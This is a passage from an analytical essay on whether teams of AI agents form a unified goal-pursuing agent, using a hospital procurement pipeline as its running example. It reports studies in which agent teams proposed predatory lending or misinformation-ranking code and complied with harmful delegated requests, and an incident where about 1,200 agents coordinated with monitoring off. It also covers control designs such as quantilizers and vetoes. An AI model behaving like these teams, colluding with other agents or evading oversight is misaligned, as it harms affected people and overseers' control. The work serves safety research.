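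## What do experiments with teams of AI models show?

The studies of shared mistakes compared models that answered questions separately. In a pipeline, models also split up a task and rely on one another's work. Several 2026 experiments compared teams that work this way with a single copy of the same model, and the teams often behaved worse. But a team can behave badly without having a goal of its own, so each result needs checking against the four properties of a unified agent: search, a consistent goal, persistence and resistance to correction.

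### A consultancy and a software team

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on twelve tasks. Every agent in the main experiment ran on Claude Opus 4.1, a model from Anthropic, where most of the researchers worked.

In ten of the tasks, a consultancy wrote a proposal for a business client. Managers oversaw the work, specialists analysed one area such as costs, and interns did one job such as searching the web. They emailed one another in rounds, and a communication director wrote the proposal. Each client's request resembled a case in which a US federal agency had taken action over harmful conduct.

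The other two tasks went to a software team, where a project manager divided the work among coders who approved one another's code. The team had to write one program to recommend news articles that would attract many views but contain little misinformation, and another to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, without spending too much.

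For comparison, one agent did each task alone. In the consultancy tasks, the researchers gave it a list of the team's roles and told it to imagine their discussion before writing, so that role-playing would be less likely to explain any difference between the agent and the team. Language models then graded the proposals for business value and ethics. The ethics criteria came from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, so the ethics score measures how well a proposal fits the developer's own standard. The researchers evaluated the software by running it and measuring the results, without using models as judges.

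In one task, a bank wanted 25% more profit from consumer lending within 18 months. It mentioned that its most profitable customers often included poorer households and minority communities, who took longer to repay or paid late fees. A single agent refused to target these customers and proposed products that would help people manage their money. A team proposed to look for customers in areas where households earned less than $45,000, sell them loans with 18-month refinancing cycles, and prepare documents to defend the plan to regulators. In a summary of the work, Shen and colleagues report that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, and the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

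Single agents refused more often than teams, and refusals earned very high ethics scores, but this explains only part of the gap in ethics scores. Across the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on the original seven-point ethics scale. When Shen and colleagues left out every refusal, the gap was still 2.27 points, about 78% of its original size.

Human raters found the same difference. They judged 74 of the proposals by what would happen if a company carried them out, without knowing which system had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38. Only one person rated each proposal, and the raters were not ethicists.

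### Ignored emails and a reversed ranking

Shen and colleagues looked for explanations in the transcripts and found that agents with narrow jobs, such as projecting revenue, did them without considering the ethics of the whole proposal. Agents with broader roles sometimes objected, but other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. The communication director therefore heard mostly from agents that had kept working on the request. In other cases, agents added a caveat to a harmful idea instead of rejecting it.

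Leaving out the objectors looks a little like resistance to correction, since the work continued as before after an agent questioned it. But nobody with authority had changed the goal, and the experiment didn't test whether the team would bypass someone who did.

In one run of the news task, one agent on the team wrote in the documentation that the system should minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be misinformation. As a result, 88% of the articles the team's system recommended were misinformation, compared with 20% for the single agent in the matching run. The team's articles also had 4.1 million views, compared with 2.7 million for the single agent's.

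The ranking code didn't use the number of views. Misinformation attracted more views in this dataset, so the mistake raised the business score by accident. The code shows two parts of the team working against each other, which is closer to the opposite of a unified agent. Someone who saw only the scores might instead conclude that the team was pursuing views at the expense of truth.

### When the gap appears

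Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents and various structures, roles and contact lists. These differences had little effect on the gap. The agents' instructions mattered more, since ethics scores fell as the share of agents told to ignore ethics rose.

The choice of model made a large difference. With Claude Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared on most of the tasks:

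| Task | Team's ethics score minus single agent's, Opus 4.1 | The same, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| Sepsis | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| News | −0.14 | −0.14 |

On the news task, the newer model improved single agents and teams by the same amount, so the gap between them stayed the same. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team. Teams running GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, and single agents frequently did better on the business goal. Shen and colleagues claim only that the gap exists in some realistic cases, which is a fair reading of these mixed results.

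The experiment offers some evidence of search, because the software teams tried a wider range of approaches than single agents and found most of the cheapest sepsis programs. It is weaker evidence of a consistent goal. The prompts asked for business results, and Shen and colleagues didn't test whether one fixed trade-off between profit and ethics would predict a team's choices on every task. The experiment can't show persistence, because each run started afresh.

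### Nobody's job to check the whole

In a follow-up, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), four of the same researchers looked for the cause of the gap, using newer versions of the tasks and five Claude models. Their software team had one project manager and eight coders, who could not message one another directly.

In the sepsis task, the agents had to decide which of two goals to sacrifice, because no program could meet both. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 to meet the first goal, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. It could treat only 14 within the budget.

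The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught or, on the news task, the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. Srinivasan and colleagues subtracted the single agent's average score from the team's. They typically ran each combination of model and team about 30 times.

| Model | Sepsis gap, percentage points | News gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −15 |
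| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −14 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −17 |
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A director therefore couldn't predict a team's behavior from how the same model behaves alone, or even from how the team behaved on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group leave a problem to each other that any of them would have dealt with alone. They used a language model to check the transcripts for whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix the problem. With Mythos Preview, the plain team did all three less often than the single agent.

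Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than plain teams. When a regression then held testing, discovery and attempted fixes equal, the gap fell to 4 points, so these three behaviours accounted for 84% of it. On the news task, they accounted for only 16% of the gap, and that result was not statistically significant. The regression can't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers observed them rather than assigning them.

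The same thing could easily happen in the hospital group. An executor told to order dialysis filters at the approved price might see that the filters will arrive a week after the wards run out. If its only job is to place the order, it may do so without reporting the delay. A single model responsible for the whole quarter would be more likely to notice that patients would go without dialysis.

### Awareness and authority

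Srinivasan and colleagues tried many changes to the team. One was a document, written by the project manager before dividing the work, that set out the safety requirements for the whole system. This gave every coder awareness of the goal. Another was a safety lead, a coder with responsibility for the finished system and the authority to change any part of it. The table gives the average gain in safety score over the plain team, across all five models:

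| Change | Sepsis, percentage points | News, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Document and lead together | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The document and the lead seem to have worked in different ways on the sepsis task. Teams with a lead tested and repaired the complete program more often. The document hardly changed how often teams did this, but Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made coders more cautious about their own parts. Using both was the most reliable change, although it still left a gap on the news task.

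Extra review did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers' prompts told them to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the system's safety did not reliably close it either. The review result is a concern for a pipeline that depends on evaluators, but the comparison isn't exact, because the reviewers approved separate pieces of code, whereas the hospital's evaluators read a complete plan. The evaluators are most likely to repeat the teams' failure if the cost evaluator leaves an unsafe saving to the safety evaluator, and the safety evaluator assumes that someone else has checked whether the deliveries add up.

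Of the four properties, these results mainly concern whether the whole system has a consistent goal. The plain team had a stated safety goal, but often no member checked whether the finished program met it. The safety lead made the team behave more like a unified agent, which usually made it safer. It also gave one component the ability to change all the others, which Richard Ngo worried about in a system built from services. The arrangement helped because the lead ran on a model that handled the task fairly safely alone, but a lead with a bad goal would have had the same authority.

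### Agents that follow the majority

Teams can also settle on a position that their members would not choose if they started from an even split. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied this in groups without roles or tasks. In the main simulations, 50 agents ran on the same model and each supported one of two opinions. At each step, the researchers picked an agent at random, showed it the others' opinions and asked which opinion it supported. The agents had no memory of earlier steps.

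Let m be the share of agents that support the first opinion minus the share that support the second. The probability that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed

P(m) = ½ × {tanh[β × (m + h)] + 1}

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and h measures its own preference for the first opinion.

If β is 2 and h is 0.2, an agent chooses the first opinion 69% of the time when the others are evenly divided, but only 6% of the time when 95% of them support the second. So a group that starts with most of its members on the second opinion will tend to stay there, with support at about 94%. If the same group had started evenly divided, it would have settled on the first opinion.

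This trap can exist only if β is greater than 1 and the preference is weak enough:

|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh reverses tanh. For β = 2, the limit is about 0.27. An agent at the limit would choose its preferred opinion 74% of the time when the others were evenly divided. With a stronger preference than this, the group would return to the preferred opinion from any starting point.

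De Marzo and colleagues fitted the formula to nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. The share of pairs that allowed a trap was more than 60% for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini model, and about 30% for GPT-5-mini. They also added "stubborn" agents that never changed their opinion. On one question about classifying gender, 35 stubborn agents pushed a group of 50 to the opposite opinion, and the group kept that opinion after the researchers removed them. On a question about renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

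This experiment comes closest to showing persistence, even though the individual agents had no memory. A trapped group also resists change in a simple way, since a few dissenters soon return to the majority. But the agents only stated opinions, so they did not search for outcomes or act to serve a goal. "Misaligned" is a strong word for these states, since it means that a group holds the opposite of the opinion it would reach from an even start, and the choices included cats or dogs.

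Conformity could still affect a pipeline whose evaluators see one another's ratings. Large groups stay trapped in a wrong majority much longer than small ones. If the formula with β = 2 and h = 0.2 also held for three evaluators that kept revising their verdicts, a unanimously wrong panel would need an average of about 45 individual judgements to regain a correct majority. The director can avoid most of the problem by having each evaluator rate a plan before seeing the others' ratings. She would also have to keep earlier approvals out of their prompts, because a log full of approvals may influence them much as a majority would.

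### Teams that behaved better

Some teams did better than the same model alone. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 49 harmful requests to six models, first alone and then in pairs. In a pair, one copy received the request and could pass all or part of it to a second copy, which saw only the instruction it was given.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 fully complied with 10 of the requests when working alone, but a pair of copies fully carried out only 2. The copy that received the request refused more often than the single agent had, even though its prompt put it under pressure to finish. Kimi K2.5 improved slightly, from 12 requests to 10. The other four models did worse in pairs, and DeepSeek V3.2 went from 15 to 38. Delegation therefore added a check for some models and removed one for others. The result bears on consistency, since the same model applied different standards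 in different roles, but not on persistence, because each request was a separate trial.

Srinivasan and colleagues also found teams that beat single agents. On the sepsis task, Mythos Preview teams with a safety lead caught about 19 percentage points more cases than the single agent, and Sonnet 4.6 teams caught 15 points more. On the consulting tasks, Opus 4.1 teams with an independent ethics lead had higher ethics scores than the single agent. Part of the advantage may come from the extra emphasis on safety or ethics. A single agent with two added sentences about responsibility for safety is a fairer comparison for the sepsis teams. Teams with both the document and the lead came close to the upper end of the range set by single agents with and without those sentences.

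*Differences in Alignment Behaviour between Single-Agent and Multi-Agent AI Systems* reports a small pilot in which AI agents looked after the survivors of a simulated plane crash. The single agent took command and gave orders, while teams of three had the advantage of sometimes leaving medical decisions to the survivors. But the teams were less stable, and their members at times contradicted one another about who was alive. If anything, this suggests that the teams had a less consistent goal, but there were only three runs of each kind, and differences in the set-up may explain the result.

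### Copies with a shared aim

In July 2026, during a security evaluation at OpenAI, many supposedly isolated instances began working towards a shared aim. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, gives a total of about 1,200 agents in the incident. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, notes that one could regard the whole swarm as an agent less aligned than its members. Alternatively, contact with the others may have made each member behave worse.

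Either way, the incident is relevant to whether many instances can come to share a goal. It is weak evidence about an open agency pipeline, because the agents were not proposers, evaluators and executors whose plans needed approval. Anderson says that OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for the evaluation, and that the agents that found one another were probably already misbehaving. He also says OpenAI believes their training as subagents made them more willing to defer to other agents. There would be more reason to worry about a pipeline whose roles were trained the same way and were not kept separate in practice.

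The aim was narrow and came from the evaluation the agents were taking. Anderson argues that future swarms will tend to have more ambitious goals, because agents with such goals need more help, but he considers the evidence from this incident mixed.

### How to show a persistent goal

A team that favours profit over ethics in every run may be responding to a prompt that asks for profit. To show that the goal persists, researchers would have to change the prompt and check whether the old goal still shapes the team's choices. They would also have to create a situation where pursuing the old goal requires a new action, because a team that only repeats its past choices may have a habit rather than a goal.

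To run such an experiment on the hospital pipeline, researchers could start with twelve simulated quarters in which they prompt it for low prices. The distant vendor is cheapest throughout, so the pipeline learns to buy from it. The researchers then replace every model, keep the log and templates, and prompt for reliable delivery instead. At the same time, the distant vendor raises its prices and a new, unreliable vendor becomes the cheapest. The nearby vendor is the most reliable.

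| Where the pipeline now buys | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The nearby vendor | It follows the new prompt |
| The distant vendor | It repeats its earlier choices |
| The new vendor | It still pursues low prices |

The experiment would need at least two comparison groups. The first would be a pipeline that faces the same choice with its carried-over state cleared. If it also bought from the new vendor, the preference would have come from the models or the scoring rules rather than from the past twelve quarters. The second would be a single model that faces the choice with the old log, to show whether dividing the roles makes a difference. The trading experiments on goal drift tested single agents with inherited records in a similar way, but none of the team studies described here combined separate roles, carried-over state and a change of goal. In Riedl's guessing game, for example,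 the groups kept the same goal throughout.

A few runs of the experiment could easily give a misleading result by chance. If 20% of the cleared pipelines and 50% of the others bought from the new vendor, the researchers would need about 40 runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

A further stage could test whether the pipeline resists correction. The researchers would delete every log entry and template that favoured low prices, confirm that the pipeline now bought from the nearby vendor, and let it run for another twelve quarters. If the preference did not return, it had persisted only because nobody had removed it. Suppose instead that the proposers and evaluators kept writing it back into the log under a prompt that asked for reliability, while pipelines that had never pursued low prices wrote no such preference into theirs.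 Deleting the old records would then not have been enough to correct the pipeline.

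## Under what conditions does separation still constrain the whole?

The hospital director has to decide how to run her pipeline before anyone has done a long experiment of that kind. But each mechanism by which the whole could come to pursue a goal depends on something she can limit. The software can't reliably select a rare plan unless it chooses from a large batch, and an old goal can't pass to new models unless something carries it over. Each mechanism therefore suggests a condition she could impose, though each condition has a drawback.

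| Condition | What it blocks | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Limited selection pressure | Rare plans that win by exploiting the scoring | The very best plans |
| Limited carried-over state | Old goals and protective clauses that spread by copying | Knowledge of suppliers and past mistakes |
| Evaluators with different errors and information | Flaws that every role would overlook | Money, time and more false alarms |
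| No shared training on results | Roles that learn to serve one objective together | Good strategies that only results reveal |
| A real power to reject | Bad plans that go ahead despite an objection | Delay, and deadlock if an evaluator breaks |
| Bounded scope and budget | Plans that buy reliability with control | Shortages that more control would have prevented |

Some of these conditions depend on others. A veto adds little if the evaluator overlooks the same flaws as the proposer. Even if proposers are trained on approval instead of results, results still shape the proposers if head office uses them to decide which ones to copy.

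Checking each component separately isn't enough to show that the whole pipeline is safe. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives an example with two components. One never requests to run a program, and the other stops without running anything when it is alone. Each is safe in isolation, but once they can exchange messages, the pair requests a forbidden program.

### Picking at random from the best plans

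In 2015, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to limit selection pressure. Her "quantilizer" ranks the options by score and picks one at random from the best fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximiser if the options are actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them.

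The guarantee follows from a short calculation. Let p(a) be the probability that the proposer writes plan a. The best fraction q of plans has a total probability of q, so a random pick from it selects each of those plans with probability p(a)/q, and never selects any other. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If c(a) is the harm that plan a would do, and harm is never negative, then

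expected harm of the pick ≤ (1/q) × sum over plans of p(a) × c(a)

If the director picks at random from the top fraction q of plans, the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of a typical plan. Suppose that one plan in 100,000 is catastrophic, and that the evaluators mistakenly rank every such plan first. A random pick from the top 1% then has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being catastrophic. The director doesn't have to know what a catastrophic plan looks like. *When to use quantilization* explains that no other way of choosing scores higher on average without making some plan more than 1/q times as likely.

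Taking the best of n plans has no such fixed limit. In the worst case, a catastrophic plan wins whenever the batch contains one, which happens with probability at most n/100,000. At n = 100,000 this bound reaches 1 and no longer limits the risk. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, analyse a rule that works like a quantilizer on a batch. It draws N outputs, keeps the top N/M and picks one of those at random. However large N is, no output becomes more than about M times as likely as in a single draw.

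| Plans in the batch | Worst-case chance of a catastrophic pick, best of n | The same, random pick from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.1% |

The same rule would help with the plans that count expired stock. One plan in a thousand had that flaw, and the flawed plans always ranked first, so the best of 10,000 plans had an expected true value of −3.0. If the software instead picked at random from the top 100, about ten of those would be flawed. The expected true value would be 1.4, about the same as for the best of 60 plans, and would stay there as the batch grew.

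To limit the chance of a flawed plan being chosen, the hospital's software would have to pass on five plans drawn at random from the top 1%, not the top five. The director then selects again by choosing among the five. If the flaw that fooled the software also fooled her, she could pick a flawed plan whenever the five included one, so the limit would rise fivefold, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200.

### What the bound assumes about the proposer

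The bound limits how much danger selection adds, but not how much the proposer's plans already contain. In the earlier example, one plan in a hundred secured supplies by taking control of vendors and warehouses, and accurate evaluators ranked it first. Picking at random from the top 1% would always select such a plan, while picking from the top 10% would select one about a tenth of the time, though the chosen plans would be somewhat lower in quality on average.

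MIRI hopes that plans to seize resources will be rare in the starting distribution, as will plans that hand the decision to a maximiser, which might score well but which few people would propose. This is plausible if the proposer writes plans like those of a cautious purchasing manager, but less so if developers have trained it hard to complete long tasks. The distribution can also change after the director has set q. If proposers learn from the log to write catastrophic plans once in 1,000 times instead of once in 100,000, the limit on the chance of choosing such a plan rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10.

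Random choice also doesn't protect against a proposer that sets out to deceive. Such a proposer could put the same hidden flaw in every plan, so that none would be safe to pick. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that picking a good-enough action at random makes extreme options unlikely, which helps with the extremal form of Goodhart's law. But it warns against assuming that a remedy for one form also fixes the others, including the adversarial form.

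Repetition also weakens the guarantee. A limit of 1 in 1,000 per quarter allows a 4% chance of catastrophe over ten years. The guarantee is much weaker if the harm comes from a combination of plans. Suppose the group loses control of its supplies only if four successive plans each contain a certain kind of exclusive contract, and 1% of ordinary plans contain one. Without selection, the proposer would produce four such plans in a row once in 100 million years. If the evaluators favor those contracts, a pipeline that picks from the top 1% each quarter could produce four in a row every year. The director could restore the bound by ranking whole years of plans and picking one year at random from the best, but she would lose some of the benefit of revising each quarter. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and also when ordinary actions tend to have very good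 or very bad expected results.

### Different information for different roles

Even a small batch needs evaluators that notice flaws. Waites (2026) argues in *Artificial Organisations*, a University of Southampton study, that AI systems can get reliable results from unreliable components the way human institutions do. An audit, for example, doesn't rely on the honesty of whoever prepared the accounts.

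Waites's test system, the Perseverance Composition Engine, writes documents. A Composer drafts the text from source documents. A Corroborator compares the draft with the sources and sends it back if any claim lacks support. A Critic then scores the draft out of 100 without seeing the sources, and the draft typically needs 85 to pass. Waites hides the sources because a reader who knows the evidence exists may not notice that the text fails to present it. The Critic has no function for retrieving the sources, so it can't read them whatever its instructions, unlike a human reviewer who has only promised not to look something up.

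Of 474 projects, 69% finished. The Corroborator flagged 52% of 733 documents for at least one unsupported claim. In 98 projects with complete reviews, the Critic's score rose by an average of 25 points between the first and final drafts.

In one case, the Composer had to summarise the themes of a literature review, but its source was only a list of search results. It first invented themes, and the Corroborator rejected them. The Critic gave 28 to a later draft that just listed the papers. The Composer then refused to invent a summary and offered four alternatives, and the Critic gave that response 85. Waites describes the refusal as neither instructed nor individually incentivised. But the Composer's prompt explicitly forbade fabrication, and the Critic rewarded the refusal with a higher score.

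The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that separating the information caused these results. All the agents ran on Claude 4.5 models, people supervised the work throughout, and the system drafted the paper about itself. The rising scores came from the Critic whose approval the Composer was trying to win, so they measure that approval. A rejection rate near one half doesn't show that the rejections were correct. Waites acknowledges most of these limits and proposes comparing the system with a single agent, and with agents that are merely told not to look at certain documents.

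For the hospital, the enforcement matters more than the particular roles. The Corroborator reads the same sources as the Composer, so a false source could mislead both. Separate warehouse records would help prevent this.

Organisation theory may suggest other arrangements. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations* reports that failures in a catalogue of 1,642 multi-agent runs match almost perfectly the problems that any organisation must solve. It leaves open which solutions would work for AI agents.

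### Vetoes that bind

An evaluator's information is useless if the rest of the pipeline can ignore its verdict. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) proposes agents in which ordinary software enforces every rejection. If a stage uses up its fixed number of retries, the system declines to answer and names the stage that failed.

In a small pilot, a model with 8 billion parameters answered questions that required four linked searches. The versions without checks answered none, and all their runs continued until they hit an outside limit. A version with checks answered eight of ten and declined the other two. Simple programs made eight of the nine corrections without extra use of the model. The pilot had only 47 runs on five questions, and Afoud and Wu present it as evidence about how agents stop, not about accuracy. A hospital could use similar programs to reject any contract longer than a year. Persuasive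 writing would not change that result, but a one-year contract that renews automatically would pass.

Afoud and Wu also propose, but have not built, a memory that only verdicts can change. Accepted work would go into one store and the reasons for rejections into another, and the system would discard the rest of the transcript. Each executor would see only its own task and the failures relevant to it. This would keep years of casual praise for savings out of the hospital's log.

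Both ideas can go wrong. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a multi-agent search for mathematical proofs that required its verifiers to agree unanimously and withheld approval when a check broke down ("failing closed"). Verification failed as a result. The verifiers' criticisms also contaminated later rounds through the system's memory, although no attacker was involved. A memory that stores only verdicts would preserve such mistakes too. The director should therefore have software report a broken evaluator to a person instead of recording the missing verdict as an objection to the plan.

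### Components with deliberate limits

The limits discussed so far apply mostly to what passes between components. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose limiting the components as well. Unlike Drexler, who welcomes a smarter system in every role, they would deliberately restrict each component's abilities and combine specialists to get broad competence.

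Their hard limits include permissions, a small set of allowed actions, a short context window, a fixed computing budget and a ban on outside communication. Soft limits discourage some behaviour without making it impossible. One of their examples is an office assistant that can read private data, read untrusted web pages and send messages to outsiders, so a malicious page could get it to leak the data. A hospital could avoid this by letting one component read patients' records and another write to suppliers, connected only by a narrow form.

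Hyland and colleagues accept that their approach yields less general capability per unit of computing, and say it shifts risks into areas where people have more experience. They argue for a position and report no experiment. Their proposal to limit abilities is harder to carry out than the one to limit permissions because, as they note, methods for shrinking models mostly try to preserve the models' abilities. Planning and persuasion are also useful for many legitimate jobs.

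Hyland and colleagues share Ngo's worry that the coordinator, the component that assigns the work, could become a single powerful agent. They suggest giving it a narrow mandate, publishing its rules for assigning tasks, using several coordinators that check one another, and referring critical decisions to people. A safety lead with authority over everything made some software teams safer, so limiting the coordinator could remove a useful check.

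### Four checks on the hospital pipeline

The director can test whether her conditions are working by changing one thing at a time. She should use simulated quarters, because a test on the real pipeline could leave wards without supplies. She should compare the results with those from an unchanged copy of the pipeline.

| Check | What a mere assembly does | What a unified agent does |
|---|---|---|
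| Change the goal in the prompt | Its new plans follow the new goal, though old contracts continue | Its new plans still serve the old goal, sometimes by new means |
| Clear the carried-over state | It forgets facts, but has no overall aim to lose | It loses its aim along with the state, or rebuilds it |
| Replace one role's model | Whatever that role decided changes and stays changed | Other roles compensate, and the old direction returns |
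| Cut the feedback step | Its plans lean the same way as before, because results weren't steering them | It stops adapting to results, or gets them by another route |

Testers should change the pipeline's goal before they replace a component. A pipeline currently prompted to find low prices should keep looking for them when someone replaces the cost evaluator. Such compensation is a warning sign only if it restores a goal that the director has withdrawn.

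Suppose she has asked for reliable delivery, but the group still places 80% of its orders with the cheapest vendor. She replaces the cost evaluator's model, and the share falls to 50%. If it stays there, the old evaluator was probably responsible. If it climbs back to 80% over the next four quarters, something else is restoring it, and she can clear the log and templates next. If the preference then disappears for good, they were maintaining it. If it returns, she should look at the remaining models, the scoring rules and anything outside the pipeline, such as the budget formula.

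Cutting off feedback to the proposers takes care because they can learn results by several routes. If they start asking vendors for copies of past invoices, they may only be trying to write better plans. The director should forbid these requests and see whether the proposers stop or find another source.

Some designs make these checks easier. Waites's system keeps lasting memory in a shared document catalogue rather than in the agents, so an operator could clear it in one place. He also proposes running the same tasks on different families of models, which would show how much the results depend on the model. But the checks can miss a goal that matters only in rare circumstances, and a capable model might recognise a simulation and behave differently in it.

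### Do the conditions make the pipeline less useful?

A pipeline that can't search extensively, store much information or take control of its surroundings will sometimes do worse, and critics can fairly ask whether anyone would want it.

When selection is limited, choosing at random from the top plans can lose little value. In the example where value and error have equal spread, the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans has an average true value of 2.3. A random pick from the top 1% averages about 1.9, so it keeps over 80% of the gain over an ordinary plan. By the evaluators' scores, the random pick beats an ordinary plan 99.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the highest-scoring plan. Sriraman and Block prove that their rule, with a well-chosen M, performs similarly to best-of-n with a well-chosen n. But they measure how often the chosen output beats an ordinary one, so a catastrophe counts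 no more than any other loss. They expect most people to keep using best-of-n unless they need performance that holds up as the batch grows.

The hospital also doesn't need everything that makes a unified agent effective. It benefits when the pipeline searches for good plans and steadily pursues this quarter's goal. It gains nothing when the pipeline keeps pursuing a goal that the director has cancelled, so it loses little under a rule that lets her cancel contracts over an evaluator's objection. It loses more from limits on memory, because they also remove useful knowledge.

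The objection is strongest for hard tasks. With thirty possible disruptions, the lean plan succeeded only 4% of the time. No setting of q fixes that. An organisation that insists on such a task will have to relax its scope limits or find a safe plan its proposers haven't thought of.

The director can apply the conditions more strictly to some purchases than to others. For surgical gloves, where the worst plan would only waste some money, she can allow large batches and a long memory. For a five-year contract, she can use small batches, independent records and a binding veto. A rival group that uses large batches for everything may well pay less in most years, and her board will see those savings long before it sees any benefit from her caution.
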